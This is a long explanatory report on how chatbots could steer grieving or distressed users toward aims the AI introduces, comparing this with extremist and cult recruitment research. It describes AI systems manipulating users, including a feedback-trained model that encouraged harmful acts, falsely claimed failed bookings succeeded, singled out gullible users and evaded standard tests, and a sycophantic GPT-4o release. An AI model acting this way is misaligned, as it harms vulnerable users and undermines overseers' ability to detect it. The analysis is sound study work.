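# How conversational AI might steer emotionally vulnerable users toward goals the AI has chosen

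## What it means for a chatbot to steer a distressed user toward its own goal

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations in ordinary language. The best known, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are general assistants that people use for searching, writing and work. A companion is a chatbot designed for an ongoing personal relationship, or one that a user treats that way. People confide in both kinds, often when they are in distress. Distress here means grief, loneliness, crisis or mental illness that temporarily makes a person less able to resist influence. Many say that confiding in a chatbot helps, but some have ended up pursuing an aim that the chatbot introduced.

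Steering someone means moving them, over one or more conversations, toward a belief or action they did not set out to reach. People do this to one another all the time, and much of it is welcome. An invented example shows how a chatbot might do it.

Daniel's sister died six weeks ago. At one in the morning he tells a chatbot that he can't sleep and would like some company. The chatbot consoles him and asks what she was like. A few messages later, he mentions that she hadn't spoken to their father for years. The chatbot replies that things between them sound unresolved, and that Daniel could write their father a letter saying what she never did. Daniel says he doesn't want to get into that. They talk about sleep for a while, and then the chatbot brings up the letter again and says that not having written it might be keeping him awake. He says maybe. By the twentieth message he is on his third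 draft and the chatbot is suggesting a stronger opening line.

The letter may help him, or it may destroy what is left of his family. Either way, he came for comfort and left with a task, and it matters a great deal whether the task was his idea or the chatbot's.

### Four places a goal can come from

The goal could have been Daniel's own. If he had arrived saying that he meant to write to his father that night, and the chatbot had told him how brave he was, it would have strengthened an aim he already held. This is called amplification, and it can do plenty of damage and is probably the most common pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to sort 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. When a conversation risked distorting a user's picture of reality, it was usually because Claude flatteringly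 agreed with something the user already believed, and less often because Claude made something up. This finding concerns beliefs more than aims, but it is a reason to check whether the user already had a goal before concluding that the chatbot chose it.

The letter could also be an operator goal, an aim built in by the company or person running the chatbot. A subscription business might want its users to keep talking, and a letter that needs another draft every night would keep them doing so. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has publicly rejected this kind of aim. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rulebook for its models, describes a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

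The goal may also come from a third party. Some services let members of the public write characters for strangers to talk to. Daniel's late-night listener might be one of these, and its author might have added a line about reconciling families or sending money to a church. The company hosting the character may know nothing about it.

Finally, perhaps no instruction mentions letters, Daniel had not thought of one, and the idea first appears in text that the model generated. In that case, the goal is AI-chosen. Company policy is against such goals too. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as its own goal and not one for its models to pursue autonomously. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* lists "avoiding steering users with an agenda" among the behaviours it wants, though a policy is only evidence of what a company wants.

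Telling these apart is hard because operators and character authors usually write their instructions where the user can't see them. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, tells the model to assume this. On Daniel's screen, a suggestion the operator planted looks the same as one the model came up with. Anyone who wants to call a goal AI-chosen must first see the hidden instructions or find another way to rule them out as its source.

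The word "chosen" describes where an aim came from and does not presuppose that the model is conscious or wanted anything. Grief counsellors often suggest writing a letter, so a program that imitates human text could suggest it without any plan. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) require more than imitation for what they call intent. They attribute it to a system only if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say this implies nothing about the system's mind or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) looks for intention outside the model, in the designer, the product or the user, and offers foreseeable effect as a further test that works like negligence and requires no intention.

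### Four questions to ask of a conversation

Origin alone does not settle whether anything went wrong. Four questions get most of the way:

1. Who introduced the aim?
2. Did the chatbot keep pressing after the user refused?
3. Whom does the aim serve?
4. Would the user endorse it when calm and fully informed?

A reader can often tell from the log who introduced a goal and whether the chatbot pressed it. Daniel's chatbot raised the letter, he said no, and it raised the letter again. Finding out whom the goal serves requires facts from outside the conversation, such as how the company makes money. In Daniel's case, nobody obviously benefits, except perhaps Daniel himself.

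Endorsement is difficult to test. Anthropic's constitution applies a similar test to reliance on Claude, which it accepts where the person "would endorse on reflection", but nobody can observe what a calmer Daniel would think. Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence of second thoughts in users' later messages and found people who had sent texts the chatbot drafted and then regretted them, using phrases like "it wasn't me". They found signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about one in 5,500. The researchers treat their figures as a probable lower bound, since a person who regrets a letter has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. Immediate approval is a poor substitute for endorsement on reflection. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with more potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs-up more often than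 normal. Successful steering may also change what the person endorses. Carroll and colleagues face the same problem in defining harm, because people also change without any manipulation, often for the better, so comparing someone with their earlier self proves little.

Suppose Daniel mentions that he has had chest pains since the funeral but doesn't want to make a fuss. The chatbot tells him to get them checked, and when he refuses, it tells him again two messages later. If we judged only by who introduced the aim and who kept pressing it, this would be as bad as the letter. Yet the aim serves Daniel, though it may also protect the company legally, and a calm Daniel who knew what chest pain can mean would almost certainly be glad the chatbot persisted. So a chatbot can introduce an aim, press it after a refusal and still do right by the user. Introducing and pressing the aim show that the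 chatbot steered him, but whether anyone should object depends much more on whose interest the steering served and what the user would say about it later.

Some people would object anyway. Carroll and colleagues mention the organ-donor form, where changing the default answer changes how many people register, and note that even a beneficial nudge can be called harmful if it bypasses a person's own deliberation. Anthropic's constitution tries to balance benefit and autonomy: Claude should care about a user's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and respect decisions that fall within the user's own life. Method seems to matter a lot. Carroll and colleagues measure it separately as covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. If a chatbot tells Daniel that chest pain can signal a heart problem, he has a reason he can dispute. Hinting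 that his sister would be ashamed of him is a different method, even if it also gets him to the clinic. None of the four questions covers method directly, so it has to fall under the words "fully informed", meaning that Daniel should be able to learn how the chatbot moved him and still not mind.

In role-play, it is harder to tell whether a goal came from the user or the chatbot. Suppose Daniel starts a story in which the chatbot plays a spirit trapped in a lighthouse, and asks it for a quest. For a week the quests stay in the story. Then the spirit asks him to stop taking his sister's calls because she is weakening the light. Daniel introduced the fiction and asked to be given aims, but he asked for aims inside the story, and this request affects his life outside it. The goal of cutting off his sister therefore came from the model, unless a character author or operator wrote it in.

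Refusal is also hard to interpret in a game, because Daniel may enjoy saying "I will never obey you" as part of the story. A refusal out of character should count for more, and so should what the chatbot does next. The chatbot's aim appears to serve only a spirit that does not exist. If Daniel knows he is playing, he might enjoy the request as a plot twist and ring his sister afterwards. But if grief has left him unsure whether the spirit is real, he can't give informed endorsement to anything, and the same sentence from the chatbot becomes much more serious.

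### How a chatbot comes to talk this way

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which developers train in stages. The model first learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of human writing. It picks up how people console and explain, and also how they flatter and pressure one another. Carroll and colleagues note that models can learn manipulation simply by imitating it. Next, people compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. Developers often train a second model to predict those preferences and use its scores as a reward to pull the chatbot toward answers people approve of. Sharma and colleagues add that developers now also use synthetic examples generated from written principles, though human feedback remains central. Training with rewards can also produce aims that nobody intended.

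One well-documented side effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. People like agreement, so training rewards it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) applied an automatic classifier to about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of them, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not. Anthropic then trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship conversations. The new model's sycophancy rate was half that of its predecessor in a relationship guidance test that resumed real conversations in which earlier models had already given in to the user.

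Sycophancy explains amplification very well but Daniel's letter poorly, because a purely sycophantic chatbot would have dropped the subject when he first said no. Persistence after a refusal needs another explanation, which is one reason to ask about it separately.

Memory and personas make a chatbot feel like a person. A language model by itself keeps nothing between conversations, so companies add software, which they call memory, that saves notes or old messages and gives them back to the model when the user returns. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) describes memory as letting a system understand a person without fresh explanation, which deepens attachment. Memory also means that an aim can last from one conversation to the next, so that the letter is still there when Daniel logs in on Thursday. A persona is the character a model presents, with its own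 name, manner and stated wishes. Either an operator or a user can set one.

According to Psychiatric Times, companions differ from ordinary chatbots in having names, personalities and memories. Users don't always keep to this distinction. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed US adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. In the past six months, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, a service built around characters. Nineteen percent had given their chatbot a name, and 35% said it sometimes agreed with them too much.

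### Who confides in chatbots

Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on the wording of the question. In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults how they use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 10% used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, while about half used chatbots at all. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Using a September 2025 survey, Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* reports a higher figure, 22% of adults. But that figure includes anyone who had ever turned to AI for this support, and only half of them had done so in the past month.

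The Elon researchers put the figure at 27% of adult internet users in May 2026, but their definition includes people who use AI for entertainment, which was the most common purpose by a clear margin. Only a fifth of the group had turned to AI when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for companionship.

Young people do this more, often in private. RAND researchers found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, up from 13.1% a year earlier (The Washington Times, 2026). That is roughly 8.2 million people. Nearly two-thirds of the users had never told anyone, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). Rates of companion use are even higher under looser definitions. In a Common Sense Media survey cited by AIBM (2025), just over half of US teenagers used AI companions at least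 a few times a month, and 13% used them daily. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% said they had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). These users were lonelier than the others, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the chatbot or the chatbot had affected their social lives.

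Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* reports that 74% of such users would have another person to talk to, while 17% would have nobody. Convenience explains much of the appeal. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions and found that people were drawn to chatbots because they are always available and anonymous, don't judge, and can't be burdened the way a friend can. The researchers also point out that general-purpose models were not originally designed to provide emotional support.

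Timing also matters. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that people who bring Claude interpersonal questions are "often navigating transitional moments", such as a career change or trouble in a romantic relationship. They are asking what to do next before they have decided.

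## How extremist and cult recruiters use grief and crisis

Sociologists who study religious conversion call such transitional moments turning points. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes a small group on the American West Coast, an early branch of the Unification Church, that expected God to restore the Garden of Eden by 1967. Every convert had recently come to the end of an old plan or was about to. One had gone bankrupt, another had failed his doctoral exams, and another had just arrived in a strange town. Most ended up giving the group their wages and all their spare time in pursuit of its aim.

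Researchers have spent decades interviewing recruits like these, their families, and sometimes their recruiters. This research is a good source of guesses about how a chatbot might move a distressed person toward a new goal, but each guess still needs to be tested on chatbots.

### Why a loss makes people open to new beliefs

Quintan Wiktorowicz, who studied the British Islamist group al-Muhajiroun for his book *Radical Islam Rising* (2005), used the term "cognitive opening" for a period after a crisis when a person becomes willing to consider beliefs they would earlier have dismissed. Recruiters can also try to create one. According to Middle East Quarterly, the group's leader, Omar Bakri Mohammed, advised starting with whatever worried the person most. He imagined a conversation with someone from Bangladesh about food prices, a shortage of doctors and clogged courts. He said these all showed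 that the country had a management problem and that his religious programme would solve it.

Most people have good reasons not to join an illegal and dangerous organisation, because joining would put their family, career and friendships at risk. If a spouse dies or a war destroys the town, some of those reasons disappear. In *Individual and Group Mechanisms of Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko call this "unfreezing". Someone who has lost their ties may accept an ideology in order to have company. But unfreezing can lead to many different new identities, and the same person may just as well join a choir.

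Arie Kruglanski's significance quest theory adds a motive, the desire to matter. Failure, humiliation or bereavement can take away a person's sense that they matter. His model has three parts: the need to regain that sense, a narrative about which actions would restore it, and a network of people who believe the narrative and honour those who act on it. On this view, a grieving person may be looking for a role as well as comfort.

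In *Black Widows*, Speckhard and Akhmedova (2006) reconstructed the lives of 26 Chechen women who became suicide attackers by interviewing relatives, close associates and surviving hostages. All 26 had suffered severe trauma, usually the violent death of a family member. Interviewees described 19 of the women as depressed and 24 as withdrawn from others. Nineteen sought out a militant religious group soon after the trauma and in direct reaction to it, while the other seven already had links to one through marriage or family. The groups promised revenge and a reunion with the dead in paradise. Speckhard and Akhmedova compare the effect of this ideology to psychological first aid because it briefly calmed the women, though it then led to their deaths.

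These researchers disagree about what a loss takes away. McCauley and Moskalenko emphasise ties to other people, Kruglanski a sense of worth, and Speckhard and Akhmedova the belief that the world is safe and predictable. The disagreement matters because a chatbot can offer company and explanations at any hour, but could much less easily provide a network of people who honour the user.

### Seven steps from crisis to commitment

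Those explanations mostly concern the recruit, while J. M. Berger's *Tailored Online Interventions* (CTC Sentinel, 2015) covers what recruiters do. Berger analysed about 1,600 Twitter accounts linked to English-speaking supporters of the Islamic State. He describes small teams that made contact with a person, surrounded them with attention, moved the conversation somewhere private and then encouraged them to act.

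Berger's stages and the other accounts can be combined into one sequence of seven steps. None of these studies covers all seven, and Lofland and Stark warn that the conditions in their model can arise in a different order.

| Step | What the recruiter starts with | What the step produces |
|---|---|---|
| Find someone in crisis | A person whose life a loss or failure has unsettled | Contact, which either side may begin |
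| Build rapport | A stranger who is willing to talk | A person who trusts the recruiter and wants more contact |
| Separate them from others | Friends and family who might object | Fewer people who could notice or argue |
| Give the pain a meaning | Suffering that makes no sense | An explanation, often with someone to blame |
| Offer a role | A person who accepts the explanation | A part that this person could play |
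| Raise small requests to larger ones | Willingness to do something minor | A history of sacrifices and risks |
| Answer doubts | Hesitation, or criticism from outside | Renewed commitment, or departure |

Islamic State supporters looked for receptive people in Muslim networks online, including some with no obvious connection to radicalism. They made themselves easy to find, answered curious people in a friendly way, and waited for a better moment to preach. The converts Lofland and Stark studied found prospects by attending other religious gatherings and pretending to be seekers.

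The West Coast converts often grew attached to members while they still found the doctrine doubtful or odd, and Lofland and Stark describe the final conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". A graduate student they call Lester turned his life over to the group's leader weeks before he could reconcile her teaching with his own reasoning. Attachment can even lead people to act without belief. McCauley and Moskalenko give the example of Sophia Perovskaya, a nineteenth-century Russian revolutionary who at first objected to violence but took part in assassination attempts out of loyalty to her lover.

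Islamic State recruiters tried to isolate people by telling them not to trust non-Muslims, mocking moderate Muslims and sometimes discouraging them from attending mainstream mosques. The West Coast group had less need to isolate its converts, because most had nobody close enough to notice the change in them. When somebody did notice, the group could lose a convert. One newly married student had become attached to Lester and the leader, but the meetings embarrassed his wife. One night he rushed in crying and announced that he was finished with the group. His marriage led him to leave, though he still thought the group's message was probably true and took months to stop believing it.

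A recruiter's explanation for someone's pain may have to compete with one the person already has. Several people who met Lofland and Stark's other conditions thought of their troubles as psychiatric and did not convert. One former soldier moved back and forth between the group's headquarters and a veterans' psychiatric ward, unable to decide which explanation to accept. In Chechnya, the militants' explanation drew on a custom that obliged a family to take revenge on a killer or his close relatives. War trauma and the imported ideology together widened that duty until any Russian could be a target.

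A role gives the person a way to act on the explanation. Al-Muhajiroun let newcomers attend religious lessons without taking any risks. In a passage quoted by Vridar's *Does Growing Dewy Eyed at the Mere Mention of Paradise Lead to Suicidal Terrorism* (2016), Wiktorowicz writes that these lessons presented the group's strategy, including high-risk activism, as the only way to salvation. Newcomers who accepted this had a role and a reason to fear not taking it up. The West Coast group made a more hopeful offer, telling converts that they would help rule the restored earth and that those who joined early would get the best positions.

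Terrorist groups tend to start recruits on low-risk errands and make each new task only slightly more serious than the last, a pattern McCauley and Moskalenko call a slippery slope. Former members can find it hard to say when they decided to become terrorists. One Italian militant remembered no such decision, only a step-by-step evolution through the people he knew. The pattern does not fit suicide attackers well. Most of the Chechen women who left home before an attack were gone for only about two weeks, and they seem to have had very little training.

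Doubts seldom ended a conversion when a believer was there to address them. If a West Coast convert wavered, the others treated the doubt as an attack by Satan and stayed close until it passed. When a soldier's mother wrote to him and called him a fanatic, he decided that he was sharing in the rejection Jesus had suffered, and he became more certain. Some members still leave. Wiktorowicz also interviewed former members of al-Muhajiroun, and Christine Fair's review of his book reports that cognitive openings recur. A new crisis can lead a member to leave a group if its ideology has no answer to that crisis.

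### How well the evidence holds up

Most of these accounts start with people who joined and work backwards, which makes every step look more powerful than it is. Speckhard and Akhmedova found trauma in all 26 women, but they also say that the wars had affected every Chechen family. They count 47 female attackers in five years, so very few bereaved Chechen women became attackers. Most Chechens condemned the attacks. Speckhard and Akhmedova accept that trauma would not have been enough without an ideology and an organisation to equip the women.

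Lofland and Stark's model has a similar weakness, because they had full information on only 15 converts, all from one group. Other sociologists have tried the model on different movements, but according to Breschel, Lofland later said he never meant it for wider use.

A better test compares people who hold extreme views with people who don't. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 127 studies from democratic countries, with roughly 350,000 participants in total, and left out samples made up entirely of terrorists. It reports each risk factor's correlation, *r*, with support for political violence, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

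| Risk factor | Correlation with radical attitudes (*r*) | Estimates pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.00 | 10 |
| Life events | 0.02 | 9 |
| Personal strain, such as losing a parent or a job | 0.13 | 3 |
| Quest for significance | 0.14 | 10 |
| Lack of social contact | 0.16 | 7 |
| Friends involved in crime or radicalism | 0.17 | 12 |
| Post-traumatic stress | 0.23 | 2 |
| Exposure to radical media | 0.26 | 5 |
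| Thrill-seeking | 0.31 | 17 |

Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in attitudes that is associated with a factor. That share is less than 2% for personal strain and nearly 10% for thrill-seeking. Post-traumatic stress has a stronger correlation with attitudes than the other kinds of distress, but that estimate comes from only 932 people.

This finding counts against any theory in which grief by itself produces extremists, but less so against the idea that recruiters exploit grief. If distress matters mainly when a recruiter exploits it, we would expect surveys of the general public to show a weak link between distress and extremism, since few respondents have ever met a recruiter. The surveys can't settle the question, because most of them measured attitudes and risk factors at the same time and so don't show which came first, and because fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs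 ever act on them. Wolfowicz and colleagues also warn that threat-assessment checklists can flag many harmless people when nobody has worked out how much weight each item deserves.

Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, took the 12 factors that the earlier review had linked most strongly to a willingness to use violence. They tested all 12 together in 10,407 people from 40 countries. Three of them kept a strong link of their own across every method of analysis:

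- moral neutralisation, meaning that a person has ways to justify violence
- obsessive passion, a rigid commitment in which the cause controls the person
- perceived discrimination against the person's group

Anger and negative emotion were also among the 12, but their correlations were weaker. In a smaller sample of 80 jihadist prisoners in Spain, the correlations for moral neutralisation and obsessive passion appeared again, while the one for discrimination was weaker. These findings are also correlational, but they suggest that what someone comes to believe about their suffering matters more than how much they suffer. If so, giving the pain a meaning and offering a role are more important steps in the seven-step sequence than finding someone in crisis.

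Wiktorowicz is unusual in having interviewed people who encountered al-Muhajiroun and did not join. Fair reports that one of the most important differences was that those who stayed out had a firm grounding in their Muslim faith before their cognitive opening, while those who joined did not. The same kind of crisis may therefore help a recruiter much more with one person than with another.

Even with willing listeners, recruitment usually fails. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who were curious enough to attend the Unification Church's residential workshops in the London area in 1979, where members gave them plenty of attention. In *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), she reported that around nine in ten did not join, and that most of those who did left within two years. Berger similarly found that most people who posted online in support of the Islamic State would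 never act.

Many recruits joined through people they knew or sought out the group themselves. In the West Coast group, the leader first befriended one housewife, and the next converts were two of her neighbours, the husband of one of them, and then his workmate. McCauley and Moskalenko say that terrorist groups prefer friends and relatives of existing members because outsiders might be informers. Speckhard and Akhmedova describe the Chechen women as self-recruited and found no evidence for press stories that militants had kidnapped or drugged them. They say they know less about what the organisations did after the women arrived. Fifteen of the 34 relatives and associates who spoke about the attackers thought that terrorist groups or the Russian security service had used the attackers, so people who join voluntarily may still be manipulated afterwards.

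### How a chatbot differs from a human recruiter

Some security specialists compare chatbots to the intelligence officers who recruit and run spies. Dexter Ingram, who led the US State Department's office for countering violent extremism, lists the officer's stages as spot, assess, develop, recruit and handle. The officer finds a person's need, becomes the one who meets it, and sets larger and larger tasks until leaving is harder than staying. Ingram sees this pattern in a lawsuit against Google over the death of a Florida man, although he stresses that the allegations are unproven.

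In *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI*, Kremidas-Courtney (2026) argues that chatbots share the main techniques of intelligence officers who recruit spies: mirroring how a person talks, validating what they say and gradually building commitment. He says an officer works on one relationship at a time, while chatbots now use these techniques in hundreds of millions of conversations.

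Both are opinion pieces, and a resemblance in technique proves fairly little, since a good nurse also adapts to how a patient talks and takes their feelings seriously. The comparison is most useful when applied to building rapport and raising requests, which a chatbot could do without anyone having planned it. It works less well for spotting and assessing, because an officer approaches someone who has access to something the agency wants.

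Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, offer a fuller framework for AI and radicalisation that combines older psychological models with research on recent technology. In their account, algorithms first expose users to extreme content because it holds their attention. Personalised material and swarms of automated accounts then make the new ideas seem normal and widely shared. Finally, extremist networks absorb the user, and human members, AI companions and bots all help confirm the new identity.

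The framework is a theoretical model, mostly of how technology carries people toward existing movements. An AI companion that confirmed someone's place in such a movement would be amplifying an aim the person already held, or serving a third party's. An AI-chosen goal is a different problem because the chatbot may have no movement behind it. It may also lack an aim formed in advance, a choice of target and a group that rewards the recruit, all of which human recruiters normally have.

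Islamic State recruiters knew from the start that they wanted emigrants and attackers, and they could choose their messages accordingly. In Daniel's case, the idea of a letter to his father may not have existed until the model generated the sentence proposing it. According to an analysis published by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, long, emotionally responsive conversations with AI could speed up radicalisation even if no user or developer directs it. If so, some of the seven steps could appear without a plan, out of order or with several missing, and anyone who searched only for a plan would overlook them. An operator or character author can still supply an aim in advance through hidden instructions, which makes the chatbot much more like an ordinary recruiter's assistant.

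**A choice of target.** Daniel opened the app himself, as most users do, whereas recruiters can pick people out. This difference looks smaller when we consider that some recruits also went looking for a group. Lofland and Stark concluded that the West Coast group had few advantages over other unusual religions except that it was there, ready to talk and make friends. A chatbot is also there, even at one in the morning, and it talks to so many people that it could change many lives even if its influence almost always failed. However, a recruiter can drop an unpromising contact and spend the time on someone else, while a chatbot talks to whoever writes to it.

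**A group that rewards the recruit** may be the hardest thing for a chatbot to replace. West Coast converts who accepted the doctrine but had little contact with committed members remained spectators. The first five converts took many months to commit fully, and did so only after the leader moved into a house that two of them shared, close to the others. One later convert resisted living with the group for 11 months, but was completely devoted to it within two months of moving in.

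Lofland and Stark attribute this change to daily and even hourly contact with believers. A chatbot can provide contact that often, and Perovskaya's loyalty to her lover shows how strongly attachment to one person can influence someone. But he was a leader of the organisation she served, so she also had ties to a group. McCauley and Moskalenko know of a few people who committed political violence over a private grievance without joining any group, and they consider such cases rare.

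## Where a chatbot's goals come from

A chatbot's goals can come from its training, the company that runs it, a stranger who wrote its character, or the conversation itself. The evidence is much better for some of these sources than for others.

### Training on users' approval

Developers have long trained chatbots on the judgements of paid raters. They could also train them on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which costs almost nothing and may make the product more popular. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the possible effects of training on this feedback. They used simulated users, partly because experimenting on real people might have been unethical.

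They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the test situations. Then they ran a loop:

1. Another model wrote starting situations, 128,000 in all. In some, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. In others, a user wonders whether to try something harmful, wants to book a ticket or asks about politics.
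2. The chatbot replied. Conversations lasted only one or two turns.
3. A language model playing the user gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
4. A training algorithm made replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
5. The updated chatbot held a new batch of conversations, and so on until user satisfaction stopped rising.

Within a few rounds the chatbot was manipulating users, though nobody had told it to. In the therapy conversations, users said how badly they wanted to steal, take drugs or hurt someone, and the chatbot learned to encourage them, amplifying desires they already had. In the advice conversations, users were undecided, and the chatbot left out the drawbacks of the harmful choice, which led many more of them to make it. Williams and colleagues admit that the advice setup was unrealistic, because the harmful choice always turned out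 pleasantly and put the user in a good mood for the next rating.

The booking conversations come closest to showing a chatbot with its own goal. The booking software always failed, and users disliked being told so. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. By asking this, it tried to talk users out of a trip they wanted, presumably so that they wouldn't complain about not getting a ticket.

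It isn't plausible that every user would reward a therapist for praising theft, so the researchers also tried a mixed population. Most users had background descriptions that suggested independence. A minority seemed gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else sound advice. It had to tell the two groups apart to get the highest possible score, and it could do so even when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible. Williams and colleagues varied personality and not grief, but someone who relies on a chatbot every night after a funeral might well show similar cues.

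Adding ordinary safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking conversations, however, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying but not from talking users out of their trips, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

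The researchers also had a model write out private reasoning before it replied. This reasoning almost always presented the harmful reply as good for the user, and quite often included a plan to manipulate the user for that supposed benefit. This looks like the planning that Carroll and colleagues, in their earlier paper, treat as necessary for intent. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, and Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from it.

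These models were small by today's standards, and language models played all the users. But Sharma and colleagues recorded real users approving of potentially harmful conversations, which makes the simulated feedback seem more plausible.

OpenAI then had a similar problem with a real product. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release.

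In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first explained the GPT-4o update's sycophancy by saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, it blamed several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests had looked good and users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch.

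As in the experiment, users approved of the model and the usual tests missed its problems. But OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable people, and the episode can't show how much of the damage the new reward caused on its own.

Neither the experiment nor the episode explains why a chatbot would pursue a goal for weeks. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding longer conversations, of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. A chatbot trained this way might well tell Daniel what he wants to hear tonight, but nothing in its training encourages it to bring up the letter again on Thursday unless doing so earns approval then too.

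### Aims the operator builds in

Suppose the company running Daniel's chatbot has told it, in instructions he can't see, to mention a paid sleep programme whenever someone reports insomnia. When the chatbot recommends the programme after an hour of asking about his sister, the advice seems to come from someone who cares about him.

*Fake Friends and Sponsored Ads* (Erickson, 2025) introduced the phrase "fake friend dilemma" for the risk that a chatbot exploits a user's trust to achieve other objectives. It focused on advertising in chatbots that people use for search. *The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) extends the idea to any AI that people trust because it seems supportive, but that pursues goals that conflict with theirs. The harms it lists are covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance.

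The argument depends on the claim that trust gives power to only one side. Daniel has told the chatbot about his sister, his father and his nights, but he knows nothing about its instructions. If he saw a poster for the sleep programme, he would know somebody had paid for it and could trust it less. But if he stays wary of the chatbot, he loses much of the comfort he came for.

Plenty of human relationships also mix kindness with a commercial interest. A funeral director is kind to grieving people and has something to sell them, and we mostly deal with this through disclosure and professional rules. Mourners might also stop buying from a company once they discovered its motives. But these safeguards work only if people can find out what those motives are, which is much easier with a funeral director's price list than with a chatbot's hidden instructions. Erickson's argument is conceptual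 and the 2025 paper relies on speculative examples, so it explains how operators could misuse trust but not how often they do.

An operator's effort to retain users is harder to spot than a sales pitch because it doesn't require a written instruction. If a company rewards long conversations during training, the model might learn to raise unfinished business just as the user says goodnight. This tactic would serve the operator's goal of longer use, even though the operator never specified it. Similarly, OpenAI wanted users to approve of GPT-4o, but nobody there seems to have asked it to urge impulsive actions. Anyone trying to establish where a goal came from needs to know what the company rewarded in training as well as what its instructions say.

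### Characters written to recruit people

Jonathan Hall KC, who was the UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation until November 2026, tried several user-written characters on Character.AI while posing as a member of the public. According to LBC's *Terrorism legislation adviser says new laws are needed to combat AI chatbots* (2024), he concluded that existing law was not ready for them. Only people can commit terrorism offences, and it is hard to say who is responsible for what a chatbot generates.

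In a 2025 report to Parliament, Hall warned that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic", meaning chatbots that extremists build to win people over. *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (Allen, 2025) examines his evidence. One character, which its creator described as a senior Islamic State commander, did try to recruit Hall, but the creator had apparently made it as satire or to be provocative. The real attacker Hall cites, Jaswant Singh Chail, had talked for weeks to a companion chatbot that played his girlfriend, not to a purpose-built recruiter, before he tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021.

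Allen tried some characters too. One, based on the Italian fascist philosopher Julius Evola, recommended the Australian National Socialist Network as a place to start. Another endorsed several identitarian groups and praised a neo-Nazi movement while claiming to reject violence. A third, whose username was an altered version of the Christchurch mosque attacker's name, said it was a thermal camera from the future and then exploded into glitter.

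The Evola character shows that the origin of a goal can be hard to identify. Evola died in 1974, decades before the Australian group existed. Either the character's author wrote the group into the description, or the author only asked for an Evola character and the model supplied a group that seemed to fit. In the second case, the author, a third party, set the general direction, and the specific recommendation came from the model.

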